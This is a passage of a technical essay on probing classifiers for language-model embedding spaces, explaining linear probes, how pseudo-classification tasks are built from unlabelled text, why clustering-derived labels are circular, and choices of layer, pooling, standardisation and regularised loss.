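# Probing classifiers and pseudo-classification tasks: what they reveal about language-model embedding spaces, and what they do not

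## Embedding spaces, linear probes and the claims they can support

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the vectors a language model computes for it. The property might be the tense of a sentence, its length, or the book it comes from. Only the probe is trained, and the model stays fixed. If the probe does well on texts outside its training data, the vectors contain information that correlates with the property. Researchers have used this method for about a decade to study what language models retain of the text they process. It is much less clear what they can conclude from a good score. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, describe a ten-year debate about this and treat it as unfinished.

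### From text to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table gives each token a starting vector, which is a list of numbers. The model's layers then run in sequence, each computing a new vector for every token from that token's previous vector and those of other tokens around it. The word "bank" therefore starts with the same vector in every sentence, but some layers later its vector in a sentence about rivers differs from its vector in a sentence about loans. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state.

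Many applications need one vector for a whole passage, which a text-embedding model provides. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small open model of this kind from Google. The model passes tokens through 24 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers at every layer, so a 200-token passage leaves the last layer as 200 vectors. The model then averages these into one vector, expands it to 3,072 numbers and compresses it back to 768. *Pooling And Attention* (2024) describes both averaging and another common method, which takes the hidden state of the last token because, in a model that reads from left to right, only that state can draw on the whole text.

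"Embedding" here means either a hidden state or the output of a text-embedding model. An embedding space contains all the vectors from one layer of one model, with one dimension for each number in a vector. EmbeddingGemma's token vectors and passage vectors both have 768 numbers but belong to different spaces. Google trained the passage vectors so that a query's vector lies near that of the passage that answers it, while the hidden states of an ordinary language model come from training it to predict the next token. A finding about one space is weak evidence about another until someone repeats the measurement there.

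### The linear probe

The simplest useful probe takes a weighted sum. Call the embedding x. The probe has one weight for each number in x, written together as w, and a constant b:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The logistic function turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of zero gives a probability of one half, a large positive score gives nearly 1 and a large negative score nearly 0.

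A probe that predicts whether a passage contains dialogue, using embeddings of only two numbers, might have fitted weights w = (2, −1) and constant b = −0.5. A passage at (1.5, 0.5) scores 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88, so the probe predicts dialogue. A passage at (0.5, 1.5) scores 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.27, so it predicts no dialogue. The score is zero along the line x₂ = 2x₁ − 0.5, and the probe has learned only where that line runs and how fast the probability changes on either side of it. With 768 numbers, the line becomes a flat surface and the probe has 769 parameters. For more than two classes, each class gets its own weights and constant, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

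If the points for passages with dialogue instead form a ring around the points for passages without it, no straight line separates the two groups. A multilayer probe, which applies a non-linear computation before the weighted sum, can draw a closed curve between them. The property is still present in the vectors, but a weighted sum alone cannot extract it. A property is linearly decodable when a linear probe predicts it above a stated baseline on examples it was not trained on.

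Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers. A probe is meant to measure the model without changing it, so the model has to stay frozen. If training the probe also changed the model's weights, the vectors would shift to fit the label, and the probe's accuracy would describe the altered model. Freezing also saves computation, because the researcher can compute the vectors once and reuse them. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, but could read saved vectors for 6,000 images a second from disk.

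The case for a simple probe is more contentious. One argument is that fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The more important argument is that a large enough classifier could compute the property itself from the raw identities of the words, so its success would be little evidence of how the model had arranged them. Alain and Bengio frame the matter in terms of information. A layer cannot add information about the input, because it receives only the output of the layer below. Yet their probes on ResNet-50 misclassified 99% of images at the input and 31% after the last block of layers, because the layers had made information already in the pixels easier to extract.

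*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, reports the opposing argument by Pimentel and colleagues that anyone estimating how much information the vectors hold should use the most complex probe available. They are right about that goal, for which a linear probe is unsuitable. But most studies are meant to find which information is easy to extract, and a powerful probe makes that harder to determine.

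### Labels without annotators, and where probing came from

Every probe needs labels. Annotators can supply them, or the researcher can take them from the text, for example by counting the words, hiding a word and using it as the answer, or noting which document a passage came from. A pseudo-classification task is a classification task whose labels come from unlabelled text or an arbitrary rule rather than from annotators.

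The term "pseudo-classification task" has no settled use, and most of the relevant work uses other names. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) used "auxiliary prediction tasks" in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) preferred "probing tasks" in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, and included some whose labels come from an automatic parser, which was itself trained on annotated sentences. "Self-supervised task" usually means a task that trains the model, whereas a probe's task examines the model afterwards. Labels made in the same way can be used for both. *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025) takes 32 words, collects four example sentences for each, masks the word and trains the model to identify which of the 32 is missing. The same labels would work just as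 well for a probe.

Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word vectors that were the same in every context. Two 2016 papers gave it roughly its present form. Alain and Bengio attached linear classifiers to successive layers of image networks and called them probes. Adi and colleagues studied sentence vectors, which researchers had until then mostly compared by using them in larger tasks such as sentiment classification. Such comparisons show which vectors work better but not why, so Adi and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from these vectors a sentence's length, whether it contains a given word, and which of two words comes first. These classifiers were nonlinear, each with one hidden layer as wide as its input.

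### Four claims

Belinkov complains that papers speak of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of a representation without defining the words. Much of the confusion goes away if one separates four claims, here in order of ambition:

1. The property is recoverable: some classifier can predict it from the embeddings better than a baseline.
2. The property is linearly decodable: a linear probe can do so.
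3. The property organises the space: it accounts for a large part of the differences between embeddings.
4. The model uses the property: its output depends on what the embeddings hold about it.

Sentence vectors made by averaging word vectors, a common method in the 2010s, retain some information about sentence length. Adi and colleagues did not expect this, but their classifiers put sentences into the right one of eight length bands 45% to 65% of the time, depending on the size of the vectors, against 20% for always guessing the most common band. *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* (Perone, Silveira and Paula, 2018) reports that a multilayer probe with six length bands was 53.0% accurate on averages of word2vec vectors, against about 17% on random vectors. Much of the explanation is that word vectors pointing in unrelated directions partly cancel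 when averaged. If they are independent, with mean zero and expected squared norm V (the norm is the vector's distance from the origin), then the average of n of them has expected squared norm V/n. So an average over 32 words will typically lie half as far from the origin as an average over 8.

A property can be recoverable from an embedding without being linearly decodable. Suppose sentence length affected only an embedding's distance from the origin, so that short sentences formed an outer shell and long ones an inner shell. A multilayer probe could tell them apart. For a linear probe, no direction would work better than its opposite, so the fitted weights would be zero and the probe would perform at chance.

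Conneau and colleagues trained probes to predict sentence length from averaged fastText word vectors. A multilayer probe reached 66.6% accuracy and a linear probe 54.8%, where guessing gives 20%. Punctuation may partly explain why the linear probe beats guessing. A full stop that occurs once per sentence makes up a fifth of the average over five tokens but a twentieth of the average over twenty, and a linear probe can detect that difference with a weighted sum of the vector's components.

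A property can be linearly decodable from an embedding space without the space being organised around it. Suppose one of the 768 numbers in each embedding is the sentence's length, suitably scaled, and the other 767 vary just as much for unrelated reasons. A linear probe can read length perfectly by putting all its weight on that one number. Yet length accounts for only 1/768 of the variance, about 0.13%, and two sentences of equal length are hardly closer together than any other two. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a less extreme case from a simulation. A linear probe recovered two underlying factors almost perfectly from a wide network with random, untrained weights, although the factors accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in the network's features. The paper's trained networks and benchmarks use simulated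 data and images, so it shows that this gap between decodability and variance can occur in text embeddings, but its size there still has to be measured.

Next, suppose we stretch the number that holds length until its standard deviation is 100 times that of each of the others. It now carries 10,000 of the 10,767 units of variance, or 93%, and near neighbours in the space will mostly be sentences of similar length. Length organises the space by any reasonable standard. But if every later computation in the model gives this number a weight of zero, the output is the same whatever the number is. The example is contrived, but the embeddings alone can't distinguish it from a model in which the number matters a great deal. To tell the two apart, somebody has to change the number and see whether the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review of interpretability methods,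 applies the same restriction to probing in general, and *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) accordingly tests linear decodability and influence on behaviour separately.

Embeddings are not necessarily better because a probe can read a property from them. Across more than 40 kinds of sentence embedding, Conneau and colleagues found that the more accurately a probe could predict sentence length, the worse the embeddings tended to do on most practical tasks.

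The four claims are ordered by ambition, but the later ones do not logically imply the earlier ones. A model could well use a property that a linear probe misses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists a type of recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers, much like the shells above.

According to their survey, each of the four claims holds only for a particular model, place in the model, definition of the property and dataset. The definition can greatly affect the result. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the researchers instead labelled each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, linear probes reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Researchers who had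 tried only the first labelling could easily have reported that the board was not linearly decodable.

### A running example

Suppose a researcher has 4,000 passages, 100 from each of 40 books, and a vector of 768 numbers for each passage. Nobody has annotated the passages, so the researcher has only the text, the vectors and a record of which book each passage came from.

A researcher can train a probe to predict which of 40 books a passage comes from, where random guessing is right 2.5% of the time, or whether the passage is longer than the median, where guessing is right 50% of the time. The researcher can also number the books in the order they came off the shelf and train the probe to separate odd from even. The odd-even label means nothing, but a linear probe may still predict it very well. Passages from one book share names, subject and style, so their embeddings are likely to lie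 near one another, and in a space of 768 dimensions a flat surface can divide 40 well-separated clusters into almost any two groups.

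## Making classification tasks from unlabelled text

The odd-even label takes a few seconds to make, and most of the labels below take little longer. Finding out what else varies with the label is harder. A researcher usually designs a task with one property in mind, such as word order, but another property that is easier to detect nearly always varies with it. If a probe uses the easier property as a shortcut to predict the label, its accuracy is poor evidence about the intended property.

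### Counting words, or looking for one

A researcher can make a length task by counting the words in each sentence, dividing the range into bands and drawing the same number of sentences from each band. Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a collection of books and used six bands of equal width. The five-word sentence "She left before the rain" falls in the lowest band. They drew 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for testing. Longer sentences also contain more commas, conjunctions and subordinate clauses, so a probe that detects any of these will do better than chance without counting words.

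Sentence length can be a shortcut in another task, predicting the depth of a sentence's parse tree (how many phrases nest inside one another), because deep trees mostly belong to long sentences. Conneau and colleagues therefore sampled sentences so that depth and length were no longer correlated. A classifier given only sentence length then predicted depth correctly 18.1% of the time, against 17.9% for always guessing the most common depth.

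A word-occurrence task is just as easy to make. The researcher chooses a word, then labels sentences that contain it 1 and an equal number of others 0. If the word is "rain", the sentence above is labelled 1 and "He missed the last train" is labelled 0. Conneau and colleagues made a single task with 1,000 words as the classes. They took the words ranked 2,000 to 3,000 by frequency, kept sentences that contained exactly one of them, and trained the probe to predict which one.

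A probe meant to detect a word can succeed by detecting the text's topic instead. Runge and Hovy (2020), in *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information*, made 2,000 yes-or-no word tasks for embeddings of entities, which are people, places, organisations and other things with a Wikipedia page. A word counted as present if it occurred both early in the entity's page and near a link to that page elsewhere. One set of embeddings came from a graph of facts about entities and their types, with no text, so it could not record which words were present. Logistic regression on these embeddings still reached an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 70.7 for common words and 73.4 for rarer ones. Runge and Hovy suggest that the entity's type reveals its field, and across all the embeddings the easiest words included "nhl", "genus" and "manga". A probe for "goalkeeper"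 may likewise be detecting football. Drawing the negative examples from other texts about football makes it harder for the probe to succeed by topic alone.

### Damaged text

In another family of tasks, researchers alter half of a set of intact sentences and train the probe to identify the altered ones. The simplest alteration swaps two neighbouring words, which turns "She left before the rain" into "She before left the rain". A swap doesn't change the average of a sentence's word vectors, so a probe given only that average can't detect it, and Conneau and colleagues measured 50.8% accuracy, close to chance. But a swap also creates unusual word pairs, here "She before" and "before left". A simple classifier given only each sentence's words and word pairs reached 63.8%, so a probe can beat chance by detecting rare pairs, without any broader information about the sentence.

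To remove this cue, they made a harder task by replacing one noun or verb with another, chosen so that the new word pairs were about as common as the old ones. The accuracy of the classifier that relied on word pairs fell to 39.9%, but some regularity must have remained after the matching. The task has two balanced classes and 10,000 test sentences, so this score is well below the 50% expected by chance, and reversing every prediction would give about 60%. They nevertheless take the score as confirmation that word pairs no longer give the answer away.

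Some altered sentences are still good sentences. For example, one replacement changed a "large round cork" to a "large round onion", which is just as plausible. When Conneau and colleagues asked people to judge a sample, the majority vote matched the label for 98.0% of sentences in the swap task but only 81.2% in the replacement task. A probe that scores 80% on the replacement task may therefore be close to the best score possible without exploiting unintended cues in the data.

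The same method works for facts. Runge and Hovy took pairs of related entities and made false examples by replacing one member of each pair. A random replacement might pair a film with a lake instead of its director, and a probe could identify that pair as false from the entity types alone. They therefore replaced each entity with another of the same type, matched as finely as their catalogue of types allowed. Frequency is harder to control. For example, North American Central Time appears in almost half of the true pairs that link a place to its daylight-saving time zone.

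### Masked words

The recipe that produces the most tasks comes from Bansal, Jha and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Natural Language Classification Tasks*. They call the results subset masked language modelling tasks, or SMLMT. The steps are:

1. Choose N words at random from the vocabulary.
2. For each word, collect k + q sentences that contain it.
3. In each sentence, replace every occurrence of the chosen word with the same mask symbol.
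4. Number the words from 1 to N in random order, use the numbers as labels and discard the words.
5. Give the classifier k sentences from each class to learn from, and test it on the other q.

Suppose the two words are "capital" and "piano". Class 1 contains sentences such as "Lima is the ___ of Peru" and "The king moved his ___ to the coast", and class 2 contains "She practised the ___ every morning" and "The ___ needs tuning". The test sentence "Trains run from the ___ to the border" belongs to class 1. The classifier must recognise this from the sentence's resemblance to others in that class, because it is never told that the missing word is "capital".

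Every set of words defines a different task. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the number of four-word tasks is

(30,000 × 29,999 × 29,998 × 29,997) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁶

The 3.4 × 10¹⁶ tasks are less varied than their number suggests. Two tasks that share three of their four words are nearly the same, and all the tasks are built from only about 450 million different word pairs. Bansal and colleagues made about 2 million tasks of two to four words from English Wikipedia.

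They wanted the tasks for meta-learning, which they use to find starting weights from which a model can learn a new task from very few examples. In each round, the model adjusts its weights on a task's k sentences per class and then classifies the other q, and its errors on those q determine how to change the starting weights. They applied this to BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in masked words, and then fine-tuned it on 12 unrelated tasks such as classifying tweets and reviews. With eight examples per class, average accuracy was 46.4%, against 37.0% for ordinary BERT. With 32 examples, the gap was smaller, at 56.2% against 55.3%.

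*Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* moved the method from fine-tuning to pretraining. It alternates ordinary next-token prediction with the 32-word tasks described earlier, in four models of 11 million to 570 million parameters. The tasks use 32 words because the next token of English text is estimated to carry about five bits of uncertainty, the same as a choice among 32 equally likely words. The models reached the training loss of their ordinary counterparts 1.3 to 1.6 times sooner. On separate evaluation text, however, only the smallest model predicted better than its counterpart, with a perplexity of 422 compared with 787 (lower is better). The largest model had a perplexity of 67, compared with 50 for its counterpart. After full fine-tuning, the two largest models scored 2 to 3 points higher at recognising names than their counterparts, whose scores were low.

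Several things change when a researcher uses these tasks to examine a frozen space instead:

- The random numbering no longer matters. It stops a model from storing the link between a word and a label in its weights, but a probe starts afresh on each task and will do equally well with any numbering.
- There is no reason to keep k small. Few examples per class make sense when the goal is fast learning, but a probe with 769 parameters and eight training sentences gives a very noisy measurement.
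- The embeddings have to come from the masked sentences. An embedding of the original sentence may contain the word itself, which turns the task back into word occurrence.
- It matters which vector the probe receives. BERT's training uses the hidden state at the mask to predict the missing word, so a high score there mostly confirms that the training worked. An embedding of the whole sentence is a more informative test. In a model that reads from left to right, the state at the mask reflects only the words before it, and the mask symbol may never have occurred in training.

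A good score then means that the embedding retains enough of the surrounding words to tell these N missing words apart, which may be very little. Grammar alone separates "gave" from "blue". The word "an" just before the gap rules out "candle", and "Party" just after it favours "Democratic" over most other words.

The choice of words therefore sets the difficulty, as Bansal, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2021) showed in *Diverse Distributions of Self-Supervised Tasks for Meta-Learning in NLP*. They grouped words with similar vectors into clusters and compared four-word tasks using words from different clusters with tasks using words from a single cluster. A model trained on randomly chosen words scored 96.5% on the first kind of task and 78.4% on the second. BERT without this training scored 43.3% and 37.7%, where guessing gives 25%. For BERT, they averaged the embeddings of each class's example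 sentences and assigned each new sentence to the class with the nearest average.

They conclude that these tasks need information different from what BERT learns by filling in masked words. The result does not fully support this conclusion, because the small number of examples and the crude classifier could explain much of the low score. The comparison between word sets is more useful to someone building a probing study. Words of the same grammatical class and subject, such as "lamp" and "candle", make a much better test than words drawn at random.

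### Neighbouring sentences

An adjacency task uses pairs of consecutive sentences as positive examples and pairs of sentences from different places as negative ones. For example, "She opened the letter" is labelled 1 when followed by "It was from her brother" and 0 when followed by "Copper is a good conductor". In *Self-supervised Meta-Prompt Learning with Meta-Gradient Regularization for Few-shot Generalization*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2023) built such tasks in two formats. In one, the model classifies whether two sentences are neighbours, and in the other it picks a given sentence's neighbour from several candidates. They used these tasks to train soft prompts, which are extra vectors placed before a frozen model's input.

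As the copper example shows, a classifier can succeed by matching topics if the negative pairs come from different documents. Bansal and colleagues (2021) dropped adjacency and labelled pairs by whether both sentences came from the same document. This worked well for training, raising accuracy on a test of scientific inference from 59.9% to 67.9% with 16 examples per class. But it would mostly measure topic if used as a probing task. A researcher interested in sentence order should take the negative pairs from the same document, a page or two apart, or reverse the order of true neighbours.

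Pairs also cause a technical problem for linear probes. Suppose the probe receives the two embeddings u and v side by side. Its score is

score = w₁·u + w₂·v + b

If a linear probe is given only u and v, the embeddings of the two sentences, changing the first sentence adds the same amount to the score of every possible second sentence. The probe therefore ranks the candidates in the same order whatever the first sentence is, and cannot detect whether two sentences match. Runge and Hovy gave their probe u, v, the difference u − v, and the elementwise product of u and v. The difference does not help, because a linear probe can already compute it from u and v. The product does, because its entries sum to the dot product u·v, a common measure of similarity. With the product included, the probe is linear in its features but not in the embeddings.

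### Sources

Researchers can split books or web pages into passages and use the source of each passage as its label, then train a probe to predict it. The probe can identify a passage from Jane Austen's *Emma* by the name Mr Knightley, without using any information about Austen's style. Chapter headings, a publisher's spelling, a transcriber's notes and a website's cookie notice provide similar shortcuts, as does passage length if one site publishes short items and another long articles. Removing headings and replacing people's names with a placeholder helps, but place names and subject matter can still reveal the source.

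Author tasks are also ambiguous if the collection has only one book by each author. The author and book labels are then equivalent, so the probe's accuracy can't show whether it distinguishes authors or books. With several books by each author, the researcher can train the probe on some and test it on the others.

### Clusters, and why they are circular

Clustering seems to provide labels that reflect a text's meaning without an annotator. The usual method, k-means, places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each text's label is the number of its nearest centre. Pan and colleagues made some of their training tasks this way, and so did Bansal and colleagues in 2021.

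If the probe receives the same embeddings that k-means used, the result is circular. The squared distance from an embedding x to a centre c is

|x − c|² = |x|² − 2c·x + |c|²

The term |x|² is the same for every centre, so it has no effect on which one is nearest. The nearest centre is therefore the one with the largest value of

2c·x − |c|²

This is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with weights 2c, plus the constant −|c|². A linear probe's score for one class has the same form. If the centres are (1, 0) and (0, 2), an embedding at (1, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1 for the first and 4 − 4 = 0 for the second. Its squared distances to them are 1 and 2, so the centre with the higher score is also the nearer one. A linear classifier with perfect accuracy therefore exists before anyone trains a probe, and it also labels new embeddings correctly if their labels come from the same centres.

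This holds even if the embeddings have no real clusters. K-means can divide random vectors into 40 groups, and the same formula will separate those groups perfectly. A trained probe may score below 100% because it has too few examples to find the right weights, but those weights still exist. Rescaling the dimensions or compressing the vectors before clustering still leaves the groups linearly separable, because the label still corresponds to the largest of several linear scores.

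The test is no longer circular when the labels and the probe's input come from different models. In the 2021 experiments of Bansal and colleagues, the clusters came from a separate sentence-embedding model, and BERT identified the right one of four clusters 66.3% of the time. The way the task was built did not guarantee this result, so it shows that the two models represent some of the same similarities between sentences, though these could be similarities of topic, length or website style.

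Gadetsky and Brbić (2023), in *The Pursuit of Human Labeling*, used this to search for human categories in images. They generated labels with a linear rule in one model's frozen space, where such labels are separable by definition, and tested whether a linear classifier could learn them in a second model's space. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the error in this test correlated at 0.93 with a labelling's distance from the human one.

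The clusters are separable by construction, but the gap between them can be wide or narrow. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić, 2024) searches for the labelling with the widest gaps, with a penalty to stop the method from putting every image in one class. The method was given only the number of classes and worked in the embedding space of CLIP, a model of images and captions. Averaged over 26 image datasets, it was as accurate as CLIP was when given the names of the classes. So for images, a wide gap is some evidence of a category that people would recognise, but perfect separability alone is not. Showing the same for text would take a similar experiment.

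Researchers can also compare the clusters with labels from an independent source. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) learned a dictionary of 2,000 recurring patterns at each layer of LLaMA-3, a language model from Meta, as the model processed sentences from *Emma*. It then measured how strongly each pattern correlated with each part of speech. Parts of speech are defined independently of the model, so the patterns could fail to match them. But if there are a few dozen parts of speech, the comparison involves tens of thousands of correlations per layer, and some will look strong by chance.

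### Letting the labels emerge

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, found a middle way between choosing the categories and clustering blindly. Their method, latent subclass learning, trains a probe on a yes-or-no question and makes it sort the positive examples into classes of its own. Each of N hidden classes has its own weights and gives the input a score sᵢ. The probability of a "yes" is

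p = S / (1 + S), where S = e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_N)

With N = 1 this is the ordinary logistic probe. With three classes and scores of 2, −1 and −3, S is about 7.8 and p is 0.89. The first class contributes nearly all of S, so the method assigns the example to that class. Training depends only on whether the yes-or-no answer is correct, and the probe can learn a separate class for each kind of positive example if that makes the answer easier to predict.

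Without added penalties, the classifier tends to put almost everything in a few classes. Michael and colleagues added two, one for using the classes unevenly across a batch of examples and one for uncertainty about the class of any single example. On the task of deciding whether a phrase names an entity, these penalties raised the effective number of classes from 2.9 to 7.0, out of 32 available, but lowered accuracy on the task from 96% to 88%.

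They compared the classes with annotators' categories, using a score from 0 to 1. A class for people scored 0.81 in ELMo, an older recurrent language model, and 0.48 in BERT. Dates scored higher in BERT (0.70) than in ELMo (0.38). Languages, laws and events scored 0.03 or less in both. Both models also grouped numbers up to about seven with "first" and "second", separately from larger numbers, a division the annotators had not made.

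The hidden classes are linear in the features that reach the probe's last layer, so training another linear probe on those features to recover them would be circular, as it is with k-means. The only evidence is how well the classes match outside categories. Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity but low power. A class for people is strong evidence that the model distinguishes them, because the probe's training labels did not identify people, but the lack of a class for laws is only weak evidence that the model does not distinguish laws. The test is not completely independent of the annotators, because the yes-or-no labels came from annotated text and Michael and colleagues used the annotators' categories to help choose the strength of the penalties.

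*Task Discovery* (Atanov, Filatov and colleagues, 2022) searches for any labelling of images that whole networks learn consistently, without starting from a yes-or-no question. It measures consistency with an agreement score. Two networks train on the same labelled images from different random starting weights, and the score is how often they give the same answer on new images, which need no labels. If the training labels follow a pattern that the networks can learn, both should extend it in the same way. If the labels are random, each network memorises them differently, and the two agree on new images about half the time.

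Human labels produced much higher agreement than random ones on CIFAR-10. Atanov and colleagues then searched for other labellings with high agreement. One network labels the images, two new networks train on those labels for 50 steps, and the search updates the labelling network to increase agreement between the two. Another term in the objective keeps the search from finding the same labelling repeatedly. The 32 labellings they examined overlapped barely more than chance, and most human categories had no close match among them. Some of the labellings divided the images by colour, separating blue skies and seas from orange images. When the labelling network used features that ignore colour, the labellings came closer to human categories, for example by grouping vehicles shown against varied backgrounds.

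A task can have a high agreement score without being meaningful. Labelling images by whether one pixel is greener than a threshold gave a score of 0.98, and networks learned the rule with 96% accuracy, although a person looking at the two classes would see no pattern. Labels from a network with random weights scored about 0.85, about the same as human labels. Discovered labellings can also be used to make networks fail on test images. Atanov and colleagues chose training images in which a discovered labelling correlated with the human classes and test images in which the correlation was reversed. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 78% to 41%.

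The agreement score can't be applied directly to linear probes. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so with a little regularisation, two runs from different starting weights reach the same solution and make the same predictions, even when the labels are random. To use agreement on frozen embeddings, a researcher has to vary something other than the starting weights, such as the passages each probe is trained on.

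### Arbitrary partitions and the running task

The last recipe divides the examples into two classes at random, without using any property of the text. Any division into two classes, meaningful or not, is called a dichotomy. If a coin toss sets the label of each passage separately, a probe can only memorise the labels, so they are useful as a baseline. If one toss sets the label for every passage in a book, the probe can succeed by recognising the book.

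The running task assigns whole books to classes: 20 of the 40 books, drawn at random, form class A, and the other 20 form class B. Each class has 2,000 passages, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The random draw replaces the odd-even numbering because books on a shelf are usually in some order. If they were sorted by author, the odd-even numbering would split each author's books almost equally between the classes, which a random draw would do only by luck.

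There are about 138 billion ways to choose the 20 books, or 69 billion dichotomies if swapping the names A and B makes no difference. Most of these dichotomies are meaningless, but a single draw can easily correlate with a real difference between the books by chance. Suppose 20 of the books are novels and 20 are not. On average each class gets ten novels, but in about 11% of draws one class gets 13 or more. A probe that detects only fiction would then be right at least 65% of the time. Researchers can address this by repeating the draw many times and looking at the whole range of accuracies, or by drawing ten novels and ten other books for each class.

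Even a perfectly balanced draw of labels leaves one shortcut, the identity of the book, which is also the only thing a probe can learn in this task. A forty-first book has no correct label until somebody draws one for it, so averaged over many draws, no probe can do better than chance on books it has never seen.

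## Choosing the vectors, fitting the probe and splitting the data

A probe on the random-books task can score close to 100% or about 50% on the same embeddings, depending on which passages the researcher holds out for testing. Before the split, the researcher also chooses the layer, how to combine many token vectors into one, how to scale the numbers and how strongly to penalize large weights. These choices usually matter less, but any of them can change a result.

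### Layers and tokens

With an ordinary language model, most researchers try all the layers and keep the one where the probe does best. This is reasonable only if the final score comes from data that were not used to pick the layer. Suppose the embeddings contain nothing about the label, and a researcher tests a probe at each of 24 layers on 400 passages. Each accuracy has an expected value of 50% and a standard error of 2.5 points, so the best of 24 independent results would average about 55%. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the real inflation is smaller.

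*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) kept the choice of layer separate from the test data. It trained 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training sets, chose the best layer for each training set on one dataset, and tested the six selected probes on others. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), the choice of layer was not fully separate from the test data, so the paper treats its scores as evidence that fine-grained emotion labels are linearly recoverable, not as unbiased estimates of accuracy.

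To get one vector per passage, a researcher can average the hidden states or take the last token's, as text-embedding models do, or let the probe learn how much weight each token deserves. For a linear probe, averaging the vectors and then scoring the result is the same as scoring each token and averaging the scores, which is how *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines it:

w·(h₁ + … + h_T)/T + b = average of (w·h_t + b) over all T tokens

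A researcher can therefore see which tokens produced a high score. But the effect of a single word is diluted in a long passage. A word that adds 10 to its own token's score adds only 0.05 to the score of a 200-token passage.

The learned version, attention pooling, adds a second vector q with one number per dimension. Token t gets the weight

a_t = e^(q·h_t) / (e^(q·h₁) + … + e^(q·h_T))

and the probe classifies the weighted average of the states. With q = 0 this is ordinary averaging, and with a large q nearly all the weight can fall on one token. The extra flexibility has a price. Fitting is no longer a convex problem, so different starting weights can lead to different probes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains three and averages their scores.

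*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for pooling on the grounds that each state holds a compressed and filtered version of the text before it, so the states together retain information that no single one does. The evidence is mixed. The research group EleutherAI found that averaging beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. Attention pooling with eight separate sets of weights mostly beat averaging, but on the second collection it was not clearly better than the last token. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), averaging did poorly and a learned softmax weighting often concentrated on a single token. I would not trust any default pooling method, and a paper that reports only one kind supports conclusions only about that kind.

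The probe also has to be tested on the kind of vector it was trained on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction to last-token states, then scored every token with it and took the maximum. The maximum did worse than the last token's score in every case. The study did not include a probe fitted to all the tokens, which might have done better.

The last token's state also depends on any text the researcher adds after the passage. Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, put a question such as "Is this tweet ironic?" after each text. In the two datasets where they varied the wording, prompts with little or no instruction gave accuracies 10 to 20 points lower when training data were scarce. Adding a question is therefore useful for building a classifier, but a researcher studying what a model retains from text it merely reads should leave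 it out, because the question makes the vector also reflect the model's attempt to answer.

### Standardisation

To standardise the embeddings, a researcher subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Without a penalty on the weights, this makes no difference to the best predictions, because the weights can be adjusted to undo any rescaling, but with a penalty it does make a difference. In the earlier example, one number held sentence length and had a standard deviation 100 times that of the others, so a weight of 0.01 on that number changes the score as much as a weight of 1 on any other. The usual penalty grows with the square of the weight, so the penalty for using length is 10,000 times smaller.

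Standardising removes this advantage, which helps when a few dimensions have huge values for reasons unrelated to the label. It also makes it easier for the probe to use dimensions that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise. Buckmann and Hill saw a stronger form of this effect when they replaced the embedding's dimensions with its principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the embeddings vary along them. Accuracy eventually fell on some datasets as they gave the probe more components, and it fell sooner and further when they scaled every component to the same variance.

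The means and standard deviations should come from the training data alone, as in *READER* (2026), which identifies the language model that wrote a response. Otherwise the test data help to define the probe's input.

### The loss and its penalty

Logistic regression looks for weights that give the correct labels high probabilities. With yᵢ = 1 or 0 as the label of example i and pᵢ as the probability that the probe gives to label 1, it minimises

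loss = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

The passage that got a probability of 0.88 for dialogue adds 0.13 to the sum if it contains dialogue and 2.13 if it does not. The second part is the L2 penalty, and λ sets its strength.

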